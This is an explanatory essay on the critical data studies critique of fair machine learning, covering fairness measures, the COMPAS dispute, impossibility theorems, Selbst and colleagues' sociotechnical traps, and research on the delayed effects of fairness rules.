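# The critical data studies critique of fair and ethical AI: context, social complexity and the response of practitioners

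## Fairness measures, ethics frameworks and critical data studies

Scholars in critical data studies, a mostly qualitative field, study how people make, interpret and use data, and whose interests the data serve. They also criticise efforts to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems fair and ethical. These efforts have produced mathematical measures of fairness, written principles and checklists, and software that looks for bias in a model and tries to lessen it. The critics object that these methods leave out the social setting in which a system operates and reduce ideas such as race and fairness to something a program can compute. Domínguez Hernández and Galanos (2023), in *A toolkit of dilemmas*, say the complaint is about a "lack of sensitivity to context and complex social phenomena".

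Critical data studies scholars criticize work in fair machine learning (fair ML) and responsible AI. Fair ML researchers define fairness as a measurable property of a model and build methods to achieve it. Companies and governments use the term "responsible AI" for their combined work on fairness, transparency, accountability and related aims. Practitioners in both areas include researchers who invent fairness methods and people who build, test, manage or buy AI systems.

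### How a classifier turns records into decisions

Much of fair ML concerns classifiers, models that sort cases into categories. Suppose a city welfare office wants to know which applications for benefits to investigate. It has records of past applications, with details such as age, income and earlier claims, and each is labelled according to whether it warranted an investigation. A learning algorithm searches the records for combinations of details that tend to go with each label. The resulting model computes a score between 0 and 1 for each new application, which the office can read as an estimated probability that the application warrants an investigation.

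Someone has to choose a threshold, say 0.6, to turn the model's scores into decisions. The model then flags every application that scores above it. A lower threshold flags more of the applications that need investigating, but also more that don't. No amount of data can show which kind of mistake is worse.

Once caseworkers have checked the applications, the office can count the model's correct and incorrect predictions in a confusion matrix, a table with four cells. A true positive is an applicant whom the model flags and whose application warrants investigation, while a false positive is one it flags wrongly. A true negative is an applicant the model correctly does not flag, and a false negative is one it should have flagged but didn't.

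Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, used these cells to examine a model of this kind in Amsterdam, with caseworkers' judgments serving as the truth. A true negative was an applicant whom the model did not flag and whom caseworkers also thought did not need investigation. The model's errors are therefore disagreements with a caseworker. If caseworkers were harder on some applicants than on others, the matrix would still count their harsher judgments as correct. Computer scientists call a recorded quantity, such as a caseworker's finding, a proxy label when it stands in for what they want to predict.

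### Four measures that can disagree

To test a model for fairness, researchers split the confusion matrix by group and compare. Take an invented case in which the office scores 1,000 applicants from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | 300 | 75 |
| False positives (FP) | 60 | 90 |
| False negatives (FN) | 100 | 25 |
| True negatives (TN) | 540 | 810 |
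| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The base rate, meaning the share of a group that truly has the property the model predicts, is 40% in group A and 10% in group B. Four common measures give these results:

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged (equal under statistical parity) | (TP + FP) / all | 36% | 16.5% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 10% |
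| False positive share | FP / all | 6% | 9% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 16.7% | 54.5% |

Statistical parity holds when a model flags the same share of each group. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto illustrate it with a lender that grants mortgages to 70% of applicants regardless of gender or race. They also give the standard objections that the measure ignores any real connection between group and outcome, and that a lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully among the applicants of one group and at random among those of the other.

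The false positive rate is the share of people who should not be flagged but whom the model flags anyway. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University apply it to pre-trial detention, where equal false positive rates mean that, among defendants who would not have committed a crime if released, each group is detained at the same rate. This is hard to measure in practice because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released.

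The false positive share divides the same number of wrongly flagged people by the size of the whole group, which shows how much of the burden falls on that group. The false discovery rate divides it by the number of people the model flags. A caseworker opening a flagged file would want the false discovery rate, since it gives the chance that the flag is a mistake.

By the false positive rate, the invented model treats both groups identically. By the other three measures it does not, and more than half of its flags in group B are wrong. No programming error causes this. Write *p* for a group's base rate, *f* for the false positive rate and *t* for the share of warranted cases that the model catches (75% in both groups here). Then:

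- share flagged = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)
- false positive share = *f*(1 − *p*)
- false discovery rate = *f*(1 − *p*) / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If *t* and *f* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, all three quantities must also differ for any model that does better than chance and still makes some false positives. Making one of them equal creates another problem. If the office reached statistical parity by flagging 36% of group B, it would flag 360 people. Only 100 people in that group warrant investigation, so at least 260 of the flags would be wrong.

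Choosing a fairness measure means choosing who bears the errors, and the algebra doesn't determine which to choose. The formulas also take the two base rates as given. Group A's 40% may reflect what its members did or how closely the office had scrutinized them in earlier years. Finding out which requires looking at the office's history, which the formulas don't include.

### Ethics frameworks and fairness toolkits

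An ethics framework is a set of principles, guidelines or checklists meant to guide how people build and use AI. In *Conservative AI and social inequality*, Zajko (2020) noted a growing number of ethics advisory panels, standards and codes of conduct, and the first public policies, from city bans on facial recognition to international agreements.

The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, which covers the Amsterdam welfare model, lists three such instruments: a data protection impact assessment, "The Ethical Guide", and the IAMA, a human rights assessment for algorithms. In the IAMA, for example, a project team discusses and answers written questions about the algorithm's purpose, the data behind it, how staff will use its output and the rights it may affect. The team's written answers provide a record of its reasoning but no score.

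A fairness toolkit is software that computes fairness measures and applies methods to reduce measured bias. IBM's AI Fairness 360, an open-source library from 2018, is among the best known. A developer loads a data set, specifies which columns hold the group and the outcome, and gets back the measures. The library also offers corrections to the training data, the learning algorithm, or the finished model's predictions.

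One correction to the training data, also described in the Carnegie Mellon University notes, gives more weight to records whose label is less common in their group than in the whole data set. Each record's weight is the frequency of its label in the whole data set divided by the label's frequency in its group. In the invented welfare data, 25% of all applications warrant investigation, but the rate is 40% in group A and 10% in group B. An application that warrants investigation therefore gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625 if it comes from group A and 0.25 / 0.10 = 2.5 if it comes from group B. Once the remaining records are weighted the same way, both groups have a weighted base rate of 25%, so group and label are statistically independent in the data the algorithm learns from.

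The correction works on any data set with the right two columns, whether the rows are welfare applicants or mortgage customers. Engineers value this portability, but critics see it as a warning sign because a developer can run the correction without knowing anything about why the two groups differed.

### Where critical data studies came from

Scholars in critical data studies first examined big data and turned to fairness measures later. danah boyd and Kate Crawford were studying social media at Microsoft Research as researchers started to mine enormous collections of posts, calls and purchases. *Six Provocations for Big Data* (Boyd and Crawford, 2011), presented at an Oxford symposium in September 2011, set out the questions that later scholars took up. The journal version, *Critical Questions for Big Data* (boyd and Crawford, 2012), criticised a claim by Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*,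 that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves".

The six provocations of boyd and Crawford were that big data change what counts as knowledge, that claims to objectivity mislead, that bigger data are not always better, that data lose meaning out of context, that access to data does not make their use ethical, and that unequal access divides researchers into data-rich and data-poor. A careful statistician could deal with several of their examples. For instance, a Twitter account does not always correspond to one person, and Twitter users do not represent the general population. Twitter also reported that 40% of active users signed in only to read. boyd and Crawford admit that some of these pitfalls may look obvious to social scientists. Their point about context goes further, because a bigger or more representative sample would not solve the problem.

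The name came from geography. Craig Dalton and Jim Thatcher called for "a critical data studies" in a conference talk in April 2014 and again the next month in *What does a critical data studies look like*, an essay in Society and Space. They offered seven provocations of their own and put more weight on power, asking whose data these are, on what terms and to what ends. They also faulted earlier critics for judging big data only by how well it models and predicts reality, because doing so accepts the terms of the people being criticized. The same charge would apply to anyone who judges a model's fairness only by a fairness measure. Dalton and Thatcher still saw a use for large data sets, which they hoped to combine with interviews and fieldwork. They also proposed "counter-data", modeled on the maps that indigenous groups and social movements have drawn to challenge official ones.

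Two years later, *Big Data & Society* published a special issue on the field. In *Critical data studies*, the issue's editors, Iliadis and Russo, credited Dalton and Thatcher with the first explicit reference to it. They named the field's subject as the "data assemblage", Rob Kitchin and Tracey Lauriault's term for the whole technical, political, social and economic apparatus that produces data and puts them to use. They described the field as a loose group of frameworks, questions and manifestos, and acknowledged that its name could offend researchers who think all research is critical.

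### Four common claims

Critical data studies is too loose a field to have a single testable thesis. In *Critique and Contribute* (2017), Neff, Tanweer and colleagues condensed its literature into four claims and then compared these with their own fieldwork among data scientists.

Critical data studies scholars argue that people interpret data even as they produce it. They decide what to count, which records to discard as errors and which question to ask of the rest, and these decisions shape the data before any analysis starts. boyd and Crawford had already made this point about "data cleaning", in which an analyst chooses which attributes to keep. On this view, a better procedure could not remove human judgment. The critics therefore disagree with much of fair ML, which treats bias as a distortion to measure and then reduce.

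The meaning of data also depends on context. Phone records may show that workers spend more time with colleagues than with their spouses, but this does not mean that the colleagues matter more to them. Dalton and Thatcher give the example of the Facebook "like". Three people may click the button under the same post, one in strong agreement, one sardonically and one out of pity, and the database stores three identical entries.

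The third claim concerns the instruments, software and protocols that produce data, and the people who negotiate over them. When boyd and Crawford were writing, a handful of companies could see the full stream of public tweets, while most researchers worked with about 10% or 1% of it and could not tell how Twitter had picked the sample. The technical set-up also shaped the research questions. Twitter and Facebook had poor archives, so scholars tended to study recent events.

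Lastly, data carry values, because people use them to argue and bargain. Iliadis and Russo cite a study in which Morgan Currie and colleagues examined four data sets on killings involving police officers in Los Angeles. The data sets differed in categories, scale and level of detail. The researchers treated such data as a rhetorical tool that can entrench assumptions, and held an event where community members worked on the data themselves.

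Few data scientists would deny all this outright. The disagreement is over what follows from it. The claim about context causes the most confusion because engineers care about context too.

### Two meanings of context

Paul Dourish, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, traced the confusion in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context* in 2004, well before the argument over big data. The paper examined "context-aware" computing, in which devices sense where they are and adapt. Their designers had taken the idea partly from social scientists, who complained that computers ignored the situations in which people used them, yet the new devices did not seem to address the complaint. Dourish argued that the designers and the social scientists meant different things by "context".

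Engineers mostly held what he called a representational view, in which context is a kind of information, such as location, time or the identity of people nearby. On this view, a designer can list in advance which facts count, and the list stays the same from one occasion to the next. Context is also separable from activity, so one can describe the room where a conversation happens without describing the conversation.

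The interactional view, which Dourish drew from sociology, contradicts each of these assumptions. Whether a fact counts as context depends on its relevance to a particular activity. What is relevant changes during the activity and from one occasion to the next, and people produce the context through what they do. Dourish gives the example of two people discussing a book. Their location is background until one of them says that the place is too public and they ought to move. The location then becomes the topic, and no one could have determined its relevance beforehand.

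He considered the views incompatible. He took the sociologists to mean that a designer cannot model context as a list of facts, so a longer list would not satisfy them.

Seaver (2015), in *Big Data, Context Cultures*, applied the distinction to the big data debate. The developers of music recommendation systems whom Seaver had studied understood context as a set of sensor readings attached to a listener's activity, while for boyd and Crawford it was the "unquantified remainder", whatever makes two identical numbers differ in meaning. Both groups considered context crucial. Seaver suggested studying "context cultures", the different ways in which groups produce context for their own purposes. Neff and colleagues found that the two views were mixed in practice, since scientists had to talk to one another to discover which facts were worth recording.

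The representational and interactional views of context imply different answers to the critics. Suppose a critic says that the welfare office's model ignores context. An engineer with the representational view will take this as a request for more columns, perhaps household size or a recent change of job, and can add them. If the critic holds the interactional view, no set of columns will be enough, because what matters about an applicant's situation may come out only when a caseworker talks to her. This stronger claim is harder to test and gives a designer less to work with. Even if it is right, the extra columns can still be useful, since a model with data on recent job changes may make fewer mistakes.

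### Who else makes the objection

Neff and colleagues place critical data studies where science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people produce and use science and technology, meets social science, law, policy and the humanities. Many people who don't use the name make the same arguments, and they include engineers as well as social critics. In 2019 boyd joined a legal scholar, a sociologist and two computer scientists from fair ML to write *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022), a standard textbook by fair ML researchers, is subtitled "Limitations and Opportunities" and covers "The state of society" and "The trouble with measurement" before models.

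Still, the two groups can badly misunderstand each other. Zajko, a sociologist, recounts a 2020 dispute about a system that turned low-resolution pictures of faces into sharp ones and gave Barack Obama a white face. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". Hundreds of people joined in, some defending this as a correct technical account and others accusing him of ignoring years of scholarship on the inequality behind the data. According to Zajko, the participants meant different things by "bias".

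The dispute also predates current machine learning methods. Agre (1997), who earned his doctorate at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988 and then became a social scientist, made a similar criticism of an AI based mainly on logic and symbols, with few statistics and no big data. He wrote that computer designers begin by building a representation of the activity they want to support, and that computing had in this way become "a kind of imperialism" that remakes other people's work in its own image. His colleagues valued formal precision so highly that they considered philosophy a failed project and the social sciences vague. Outside critics could expect to hear that they had missed some basic point.

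The most useful part of Agre's essay explains why criticism made so little impression on his former colleagues. He argued that AI researchers were committed to a method, not to any particular theory. They expected each mechanism they built to prove inadequate eventually, and they valued it for exposing the problems the next one would have to solve. An outsider who showed that a mechanism left something out had therefore only told them what to build next. Fair ML researchers can respond to critiques of their measures in the same way, by writing a better measure.

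## The argument that fairness belongs to social systems and not to models

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argued that fair ML researchers attribute fairness to the wrong object, a problem that a better fairness measure could not fix. Courts and employers can be fair or unfair, but a risk score is only one part of what a court does. They wrote that calling the score fair apart from that setting is "a category error, or as we posit here, an abstraction error".

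Abstraction in computer science means describing a system by its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them, and ignoring everything else. Programmers could do little without it, and Selbst and colleagues don't want to give it up, but they object to where fair ML researchers usually draw the system's boundary. Almost all of the field's papers cover the model, its data and its predictions, but leave out the setting in which the predictions are used, such as the judge who reads a risk score and the court where she works.

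The weaker form of the argument is that nobody can tell from a model alone whether the people it affects are treated fairly, and most of the paper's examples depend only on this claim. The stronger form, that fairness cannot be a property of a model, goes too far, since a shop scale that reads heavy for some customers is faulty even if the shopkeeper corrects for it.

Selbst and colleagues describe five "traps" and propose a remedy for each, drawn from science and technology studies. Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, two of Selbst's co-authors, had previously written formal work on fairness. Fair ML researchers have some answer to every trap, though some answers are much stronger than others.

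### The framing trap

A designer falls into the framing trap by modelling only part of the system that has to be fair. Selbst and colleagues distinguish three frames. In the algorithmic frame, a researcher asks only how well a model reproduces the labels in its data. In the data frame, where most fair ML researchers work, she also questions the data and compares results across groups. The sociotechnical frame also includes the people and institutions that act on the model's output.

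Their example is a hearing where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. A tool estimates the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. The judge sees the estimate as a recommendation and then releases the defendant, sets bail or orders detention. She may follow the estimate, ignore it, or depart from it more readily for some defendants than for others.

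Suppose a tool scores 1,000 defendants from each of two groups and flags 300 in each, which satisfies statistical parity. Suppose also that judges detain only flagged defendants, but detain 90% of those flagged in the first group (270 people) and 60% in the second (180 people). An auditor who examined only the tool would report no disparity, yet defendants in the first group are one and a half times as likely to be in jail.

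The outcome also depends on which flags the judges overrule. Suppose 100 of the 300 flags in each group are mistakes. In the second group judges overrule 120 flags, so if they are good at spotting errors, they could release everyone the tool flagged wrongly. In the first group they overrule only 30, so at least 70 wrongly flagged defendants stay in jail however careful the judges are.

The remedy is "heterogeneous engineering", the sociologist John Law's term for designing the human and technical parts together. A mobile phone, for example, needs masts, chargers, billing contracts, regulators and standards bodies as well as a handset. Selbst and colleagues recommend drawing the system's boundary to include at least one technical element and one social element.

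Engineers can do this by adding the judge to the model. The detention rate in the example is the share of people flagged multiplied by the share of flags that judges follow. For the court to detain 180 people from each group, the tool should flag 200 from the first (200 × 0.9 = 180) and 300 from the second (300 × 0.6 = 180). The detentions would then satisfy statistical parity, although the flags would not. This is a good but partial reply, and it also confirms the weaker form of the critique, because the designer had to look outside the model to decide what it should do. The correction works only if judges keep following the same share of flags once the tool flags fewer people, which researchers can check only in courts or, less directly, in experiments on how people use risk scores.

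### The portability trap

Programmers value code that works anywhere, and some fair ML researchers have written "fair wrappers" that fit around any classifier. The portability trap is the failure to see that a method designed for one social setting may give misleading results or do harm in another.

Selbst and colleagues borrow their example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers had developed for West Africa. The equipment failed there because the engineers had assumed different standards for electrical sockets and had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for the electricity. Akrich called such built-in expectations about users "scripts". Selbst and colleagues propose that developers describe the script of their software, including its intended uses and limits, because even moving a tool from one court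 district to another can make it fail.

Methods for adapting a model to new data treat a new setting as a change in how often certain features and labels occur together. Selbst and colleagues doubt that this approach can express differences like that between hiring and sentencing.

The formal reply is to state the assumptions that a method needs, so that a developer can check whether they hold in the new setting. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) had already shown how to do this in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, which divides a decision into three "spaces". The construct space contains the qualities that should determine the decision, such as a college applicant's potential or grit. The observed space contains the available records, such as grades and test scores. The decision space contains the outcomes. An algorithm can only map records to outcomes, so any claim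 about whether it treats applicants fairly according to their real qualities depends on an assumption about how those qualities relate to the records.

Friedler and colleagues described two such assumptions and proved that each supports a different kind of method. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that the records closely reflect applicants' real qualities, so applicants who look similar on paper are similar. Under this assumption, a rule is fair if it gives similar outcomes to applicants with similar records. The second, "we're all equal", is that groups have nearly the same distribution of real qualities, whatever the records show. Under this assumption, a rule that gives the groups similar outcomes avoids discrimination.

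Each method goes wrong under the other assumption. Suppose a test understates the ability of one group by 50 points and a college admits everyone who scores above 1,200. The college treats applicants with identical scores identically, but members of that group need a true ability above 1,250 to get in. If instead the test is accurate and one group is better prepared, equal admission rates will lead the college to reject some of that group's members in favour of weaker applicants.

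No one can settle the matter from the records, since the construct space is by definition what the records may fail to show. Friedler and colleagues add that "we're all equal" need not be a factual belief. A college may accept that groups differ in preparation and still decide that applicants should not be disadvantaged by the schools they happened to attend. Selbst and colleagues cite this framework with approval. The critics and the formal researchers therefore largely agree on portability, and some people belong to both groups.

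### The formalism trap and the impossibility result

The formalism trap is to assume that a mathematical definition can capture the whole meaning of a concept such as fairness. Selbst and colleagues object that there is no mathematical way to choose between conflicting definitions, and that there may be no adequate definition. A proof supports the first objection.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived it from the confusion matrix. Let *p* and *t* again be a group's base rate and the share of real cases that the tool catches, its true positive rate. Let *v* be the tool's precision, the share of flags that are correct, which is 1 minus the false discovery rate. In a group of *N* people the tool makes *ptN* correct flags. If a share *v* of all flags is correct, there must be (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong flags for every correct one. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1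 − *p*)*N* people whom the tool should not flag gives the false positive rate:

*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

If two groups have the same *v* and *t* but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ too, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly. Take two groups of 100 defendants and a tool with a precision and a true positive rate of 80% in both:

| | First group | Second group |
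|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Correct flags | 40 | 16 |
| Wrong flags | 10 | 4 |
| Precision | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

Flagged defendants are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but a defendant who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first. If a designer lowers the first group's false positive rate to 5% and keeps precision at 80%, the identity requires the true positive rate to fall to 20%, so the tool misses 40 of the 50 people who will reoffend. If the true positive rate stays at 80% instead, precision has to rise to about 94%. That requires a better predictor, and flagged defendants in the first group would then be more likely to reoffend than those in the second.

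Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores without a threshold. The first of its three conditions, calibration, requires that in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3, for example, turn out to be real cases. The second requires real cases to have the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for people who are not real cases. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly.

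Let *y* be the average score of real cases and *x* the average score of everyone else, and suppose both are the same in every group. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, *p*, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, or (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*). Two groups with different base rates can both satisfy this equation only if *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. Every real case then has a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, which shows that if these conditions nearly hold, base rates must be nearly equal or prediction nearly perfect.

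### The dispute over COMPAS

Both papers responded to a public argument about COMPAS, a Northpointe tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's 2016 investigation, *Machine Bias*, compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with arrests over the next two years. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

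Northpointe reanalysed the data and "unequivocally" rejected the conclusion of racial bias in *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, equivant. It based its case on precision, the share of forecasts of reoffending that were correct. ProPublica's own precision figures for the two groups were close. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) reports 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

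Chouldechova found base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the same data. Putting these figures into the identity gives false positive rates of about 44% and 23%, almost exactly what ProPublica had reported. Both sides had calculated correctly but used different measures.

The difference in base rates does not explain the whole gap, however. If precision and the true positive rate had been the same for both groups, the Black false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times the white one. The actual ratio was about 1.9, because COMPAS correctly flagged 72% of the Black defendants who reoffended but only 52% of the white defendants who did. Its slightly higher precision for Black defendants only partly offset this. Some gap was unavoidable at equal precision, but its size depended on the tool and the threshold.

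Judges and defendants have reason to care about different measures. Calibration matters to a judge because, if a score of 7 meant a 60% risk for one racial group and a 45% risk for another, the judge would have reason to read the same score differently by race. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly labelled high-risk. Chouldechova calculated how this chance could affect penalties under a simple policy that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between groups is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If that difference were 12 months, ProPublica's rates would mean an average of about 2.6 extra months for Black defendants who would not reoffend.

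The same error rates mean something different when a high score brings help. Chouldechova mentions a tool for federal courts meant to guide efforts to reduce risk, so a flag can bring a benefit. She wrote that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one" two years before Selbst and colleagues made a similar point at greater length.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a processing error that left too many reoffenders in ProPublica's data set. Correcting it lowers the overall two-year recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the precision figures, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. The correction therefore affects ProPublica's main finding less than the numbers that Northpointe relied on.

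A larger difficulty is that the records show arrests, which are only a proxy for crimes. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) describes two groups that reoffend equally often, but the police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime. Suppose half the people in each group reoffend, and the police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 40% in the other. The recorded base rates are then 40% and 20%. When a tool is tested on these records, the fairness measures conflict as much as they would if the groups really reoffended at those rates.

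### What the theorem proves

The theorem shows that no way of assigning scores can satisfy all three conditions when recorded base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, this applies to judges who estimate risk in their heads as much as to software, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

The result shows that these particular conditions conflict, not that a fair decision is impossible. It does not show which of them a court should give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation. Like the simpler formulas, it takes the base rates as given and cannot explain why they differ. The conflict would shrink if a court could improve its predictions or if a social programme brought the base rates closer together.

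Selbst and colleagues conclude that the choice between definitions of fairness must depend on the social setting. When an employer screens job applications, a false positive creates a little extra work at the interview stage, whereas a false negative ends a candidate's chances. In a criminal court, a false positive can keep someone in jail. Few of the researchers who proved the results would disagree with this conclusion. The theorem is strong evidence that someone must make a value judgment, but it does not support the further claim that every formal definition is inadequate, which needs separate arguments.

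### Procedure, meaning and causal models

Selbst and colleagues give three such arguments, one of which is that fairness is often procedural. An employer who fires someone because of her race breaks the law, while one who fires the same person for another reason may not, although the outcome is identical. Fair ML researchers have turned a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission into a formula, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. An employer who hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants fails it, because the ratio is 70%. In law, this failure only begins the case. The employer may show that its hiring test relates to the job, and the applicant may then show that an equally effective and less discriminatory test was available.

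Fairness also depends on cultural meaning, because people draw distinctions all the time and only some are wrongful. It is contestable too, since legislatures, courts and social movements change what counts as discrimination. Anyone who writes a definition into software is therefore taking one side of an ongoing argument.

The remedy comes from research by Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker on how new technologies settle into a standard form. Different groups at first want different things from an invention. Their disagreement ends when the influential groups consider their problem solved, which Pinch and Bijker call "closure". Selbst and colleagues worry that fair ML researchers could bring about closure too early by redefining fairness as something a computer can calculate. They want researchers to keep the definition of fairness open and work with the people the tools affect. They also suggest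 procedures outside the model, such as a hearing at which a defence lawyer can challenge a score.

Some computer scientists consider the social side of fairness outside their job. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, report hearing from colleagues and peer reviewers that mathematical correctness matters far more than social considerations. Bian and You disagree, but they also want better fairness measures. Most measures in their survey of the field handle a single protected attribute, often with only two values.

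Their survey includes causal definitions, which come closest to the legal question of why a decision came out as it did. A causal model is a set of equations that specify how each variable depends on others and on unobserved background factors. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. To test a loan decision about a woman, a researcher holds fixed everything gender does not affect, changes her gender in the model, and recalculates the variables that depend on it, such as her working hours and income. If the prediction changes, it is not counterfactually fair.

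That rule treats every effect of gender as illegitimate. A broader definition lets the researcher permit some causal paths and rule out others. She might allow the lender to use current income, even where gender has influenced it, but not a career break. This takes in much more of the context than an error rate does, but someone still has to decide which paths are acceptable, because the equations do not determine that. The equations also have to be correct, which the data alone can seldom confirm. Selbst and colleagues quote the sociologist and legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who holds that one can understand discrimination only with "situated cultural knowledge" of a society's categories. A causal diagram can record that knowledge once someone has it.

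Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, tries to test the process more directly. A model might favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so the two biases cancel and the outcomes look equal. To detect this, the researchers calculate how much each feature contributed to each decision, then train a second model to predict people's group from those contributions alone. If its predictions are better than chance, the features contribute differently to the first model's decisions about each group.

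Ferrara also criticises audits that reduce fairness to a single number. In a subgroup of 20 people with a true flag rate of 30%, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 1 point in a subgroup of 2,000. Ferrara therefore replaces fixed cut-offs with statistical tests that account for group size. These methods bring formal work nearer to what lawyers mean by equal treatment, but they don't give a defendant reasons or a chance to reply, which are also part of a fair procedure.

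### The ripple effect trap and delayed harm

Even a well-chosen definition of fairness can fail if the tool changes the setting it enters. Selbst and colleagues call the failure to foresee this the ripple effect trap. A judge who sees scores every day may come to think differently about her own expertise. A court that has a score for dangerousness but none for rehabilitation may put more weight on keeping dangerous people locked up and less on rehabilitation. People may also adapt to the tool. COMPAS relied partly on a questionnaire with questions such as how many of a defendant's friends had been arrested, and a defendant can easily guess which answers look bad.

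Earlier studies of technology describe patterns that designers can look for. One is that groups in an organisation often use a new machine to strengthen their position. When two similar hospitals introduced CT scanners, for example, radiologists and technicians fought over who could run them and interpret the images. Selbst and colleagues advise designers to work through "what if" scenarios and run pilot studies before full deployment.

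Formal researchers had started on one part of this problem a year earlier. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) asked in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* whether fairness rules help the groups they are meant to protect once decisions have had time to take effect. In their model, a bank lends to some applicants, and each borrower's credit score rises after repayment or falls after default. They ran the model on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, adding 75 points for repayment and subtracting 150 for default.

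A borrower who repays with probability *r* can expect a change of 75*r* − 150(1 − *r*) points, which is positive only if *r* is above two thirds. The bank has a break-even point of its own. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it profits only from applicants with *r* above 80%, and if the ratio is ten, above about 91%:

| Chance of repayment | Expected change in score | Bank's expected return, loss 4 times profit | Bank's expected return, loss 10 times profit |
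|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| 75% | +18.75 | −0.25 | −1.75 |
| 60% | −15 | −1.0 | −3.4 |

(Returns are in multiples of the profit on one repaid loan.)

A bank that only maximises profit turns away the applicant with a 75% chance of repaying, who would probably have benefited from the loan. A fairness rule can correct this by making the bank lend more to the disadvantaged group, but it can also make the bank lend too much. With a ratio of four, a rule of equal lending rates led to so many loans to Black applicants with poor prospects that the group's average score fell. With a ratio of ten, the bank was already so cautious that the same rule did not cause this harm. A rule of equal true positive rates avoided the harm in both simulations, though Liu and colleagues proved that it too can cause harm in other conditions.

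The same definition of fairness thus helped or hurt the disadvantaged group depending on the bank's costs, which are not part of the definition. This ripple effect, derived formally, supports the critics. The derivation also allowed Liu and colleagues to suggest a better approach than either rule, in which the bank directly maximises the disadvantaged group's average improvement, subject to a limit on lost profit. They add that fairness rules help in a wider range of cases if the bank underestimates the group's ability to repay.

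Later work shows that effects over time can also favour fairness. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) studied a lender that uses historical data to choose a compromise between its own costs and fairness. They asked when a fairer compromise would have turned out at least as good on both counts after the loans had changed the applicants. For a rule that never lowers any group's acceptance rate, they found that this happens if accepting disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point leads to lower future costs for the lender than rejecting them. If the rule can also lower the advantaged group's acceptance rate, the lender's gain on one group must exceed its loss on the other. In credit-score data, policies that gave fairness only a small weight did worse than fairer ones when the lender counted only the costs of loans it made.

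Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a lender that judges itself by accuracy can improve its results because applicants have become less creditworthy, so a gain for the lender doesn't prove that anyone else is better off. They also cite a 2024 result by Somerstep and co-authors that the effects of decisions can remove the conflict between fairness measures. In that case, the policy itself partly determines the base rates in Chouldechova's identity.

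All these results depend on knowing how decisions change people. Liu and colleagues simulate a single round of lending and assume that a refusal leaves an applicant's score unchanged on average. Measuring the actual effects could require experiments, and Valdrighi and colleagues mention the ethical problem of deciding bail by a coin flip. The models also leave out the judge's changing idea of her role and disputes like the one over the CT scanners. Ferrara extends the analysis to networks, where a route planner can speed up traffic overall but take passing trade away from one neighbourhood's shops. This captures more of the indirect effects, but only those that a researcher has thought to represent.

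### The solutionism trap

Fair ML researchers start with a model and improve it, so they may never consider having no model. Selbst and colleagues call this the solutionism trap. They describe two situations in which modelling will not work. In the first, the meaning of fairness is politically disputed or changing. In the second, the setting is too complex, or depends on too much that nobody can measure, to be modelled usefully.

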